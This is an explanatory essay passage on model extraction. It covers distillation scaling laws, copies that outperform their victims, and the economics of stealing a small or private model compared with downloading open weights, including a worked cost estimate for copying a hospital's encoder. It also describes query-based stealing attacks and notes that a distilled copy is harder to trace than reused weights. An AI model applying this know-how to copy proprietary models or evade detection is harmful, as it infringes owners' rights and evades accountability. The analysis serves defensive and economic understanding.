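Skills are the most promising thing to take from a small network, since developers keep fitting more of them into the same number of parameters. The best evidence on how well skills transfer comes from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and looked for rules that predict how good a student will be.

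They measured quality by cross-entropy, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. For a model that learns directly from text, it follows the pattern

$$L(N,D)=E+\Big(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\Big)^{\gamma}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted to experiments. More parameters and more text both help, with diminishing returns, and $E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove.

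A student model's performance depends on its size, the amount of text it is trained on and the teacher's cross-entropy. The teacher's size matters only through its effect on that cross-entropy, so a small model trained on a great deal of text can be as good a teacher as a larger one trained on less. A better teacher usually produces a better student, but past some point the student learns less from a stronger teacher, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. When Busbridge and colleagues included the compute used to run the teacher, the best choice was often a teacher only slightly larger than the student.

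These results suggest that a small victim model could be a reasonable teacher for a small copy, but they also show limits to what theft can achieve. With enough text and computing power, ordinary training always did at least as well as distillation. Distillation was more efficient only when the student's budget was modest and the teacher already existed or had other uses. A thief meets the second condition because someone else has paid for the teacher. Anyone who downloads an open-weight teacher meets it too, and also gets the full probabilities that the students in these experiments learned from, which most commercial APIs don't provide.

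Developers have sometimes found that a smaller teacher works better. Lambert adds that open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them, and that finding good prompts is often the hardest part of making the training data. A copier has to find those prompts whether the answers come from a stolen service or a free model.

### When a copy surpasses its teacher

A small network may be a useful source for someone who wants a strong model, because copies sometimes surpass their victims. In Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, some student models reached lower cross-entropy than their teachers. This can happen in several ways.

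A copy (the student) can average out random mistakes made by the original model (the teacher). Suppose a teacher answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, with mistakes scattered at random. If the student is trained on 25 answers to very similar questions and learns the majority view, it will be right about 98% of the time. But if the teacher always makes the same mistake on a certain kind of question, the student will learn that mistake, however many answers it is trained on.

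Training a copy on several victims can also help. Tamber and colleagues joined the embeddings from OpenAI and Cohere end to end and trained one copy on both. It averaged 57.7 over six search tests, higher than copies of a single victim (56.7 and 55.0) but lower than either original. *From Essence to Defense* (2025), a paper on protecting encoders, cites earlier work in which copies made from several victims beat them at translation and at judging sentiment. It also reports that the copied radiology model described earlier outperformed its victim. According to *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, that attack used another model to enrich the reports, so the improvement may not have come from the victim.

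The student may also bring knowledge of its own. In weak-to-strong training, a capable model learns a task from the answers of a weaker one. In 2023, OpenAI researchers tried this with GPT-4 as the student and a model about as capable as GPT-2 as the teacher. On language tasks, the student came close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above its teacher. GPT-4 already had that ability, and it mainly learned from the teacher's answers which task to perform. An attacker who owns such a student already has a model with more general knowledge than the small network could provide.

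Surpassing the victim is therefore a poor measure of whether a theft was worthwhile. Liu and colleagues copied seven encoders of different designs, all trained on CIFAR-10, into a ResNet-34. One victim led to 26.9% accuracy on traffic signs and its copy to 41.7%, but the encoder they had trained on the same number of images without a victim reached 71.4%. Five of the seven copies did worse than this encoder, even though all five outperformed their victims.

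### Why downloading is usually the better plan

The general argument against stealing from a small network is that it holds less knowledge than a large one, and large open-weight models are free to download. Someone who wants general knowledge would therefore do better to download one of those.

This argument is about motive, and it would hold even if copying were perfect. An attacker can copy a small encoder fairly well, transfer many of a small model's skills to another model, and write down some of its facts. Papers on extraction mostly test whether such copying is possible. The experiments on Clarifai, OpenAI and Cohere all found that it was, but in each case an honest developer had something at least as good available.

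The need for a small, cheap model doesn't change this, because a developer can download one or distil an open model, as with specialised models. The argument is weaker where open models don't cover the field, lag behind in some skill, or have restrictions on their use.

### An encoder trained on private images

Suppose a hospital group has trained a small encoder on millions of its own scans, or a satellite company has trained one on unpublished images. The encoder holds far less knowledge overall than a large open model, but it may hold more about tissue or crops than any public model does. If so, the premise that open models hold more is false for the field that matters.

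Such an encoder can also be more valuable than the diagnostic classifiers discussed earlier, because it reduces the cost of every later task. If a task needs $n_0$ expert labels with the best public encoder and $n_1$ with the private one, then over $K$ tasks at $p$ dollars a label, a copy saves

$$K\,(n_0-n_1)\,p$$

In an invented example, each task needs 8,000 labels with a public encoder and 4,000 with a copied one. At $5 per label, the copy saves $20,000 on one task and $200,000 on ten. Copying the encoder with 100,000 queries at 5 cents each would cost $5,000. If the public encoder needs only 4,500 labels per task, the saving over ten tasks falls to $25,000, which is little reward for the legal risk. An attacker would have to try the public encoder first to know which case applied.

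The copying is less certain to work as well on X-rays as it did on everyday photographs. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, images from an unrelated collection were as useful for copying as the victim model's own training images. But those victim models were trained on small pictures of ordinary things, and photographs of food and animals differ much less from each other than from X-rays. A rival clinic with its own scans wouldn't face this problem.

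The hospital could also offer only diagnoses, not embeddings. The house-number test suggests that this would remove most of the general value, although an attacker could still copy the diagnostic task. *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) studies attackers who see only a classifier's top answer and can make very few queries, and finds that existing defences don't reliably stop them. The private encoder is therefore an exception to the argument for downloading, but its broad knowledge is limited to one field.

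### A small model with a secret teacher

A company might also keep its best model private and sell only a small version distilled from it. Outsiders would then have access to the large model's abilities only through the small model's answers. If the large model is far better than every open model at, say, finding software faults, the small version may retain some of that advantage, and an attacker could copy it by querying the small model on that task.

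The small version would retain facts less well, because its size limits how many it can store, regardless of how many its teacher stores. Anthropic's smaller models give a rough idea of the difference, though they may not be distilled from the larger ones. In Li's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 47.1% of the factual questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 up to 75.1%. GLM-4-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, answered 50.6% correctly. Some of Haiku's shortfall may come from refusing to guess, but it would still be a poor model to copy for factual knowledge.

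Skills would be copied twice, and some could be lost each time. If the small version keeps 80% of the secret model's lead over open models, and the thief's copy keeps 80% of that, 64% is left. The second loss could be small, though, if the thief's model is at least as large as the victim. The copy's value depends on whether the remaining lead is still worth having when the copy is ready. A lead in skill may last only months, because open models of a given size improve so quickly on reasoning tests.

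A small general model is most worth copying in this case, provided the attacker wants a particular skill and has a strong open model to start from. If the company also sells the large model, the attacker will usually get better answers from that one, and the small model is attractive mainly because it costs less to query or has weaker protection.

### Weights that are free only for some uses

Some open-weight models are free to download but have licences that restrict their use, for example by allowing only research or excluding certain applications. A start-up that wants to sell a product can't treat such a model as a free substitute, so the last premise of the argument fails in the start-up's case.

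Stealing from an API is still a strange solution, because it replaces a breach of one company's licence with a breach of another's terms and adds the cost of making an imperfect copy. The start-up could instead look for a model with a more permissive licence, pay for commercial rights, or train its own small model. Copying would make financial sense only if none of these were available at a reasonable price and the expected penalty for extraction were lower than the penalty for using the restricted weights.

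Using a model's weights and training a copy on its answers carry different chances of discovery, because shared made-up answers can reveal that a product runs on someone else's weights. In Li's tests, models with the same weights typically gave the same wrong answer to 30% to 55% of the obscure questions that both got wrong, while models from different companies typically shared no wrong answers. A copy trained on another model's answers may share fewer of its mistakes, so the evidence against it would be weaker.

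A buyer who doesn't care about the law has even less reason to steal from a small network, because they can download a better model's weights and ignore the licence. Once the buyer has the weights, the model's owner can't close their account or limit their queries.
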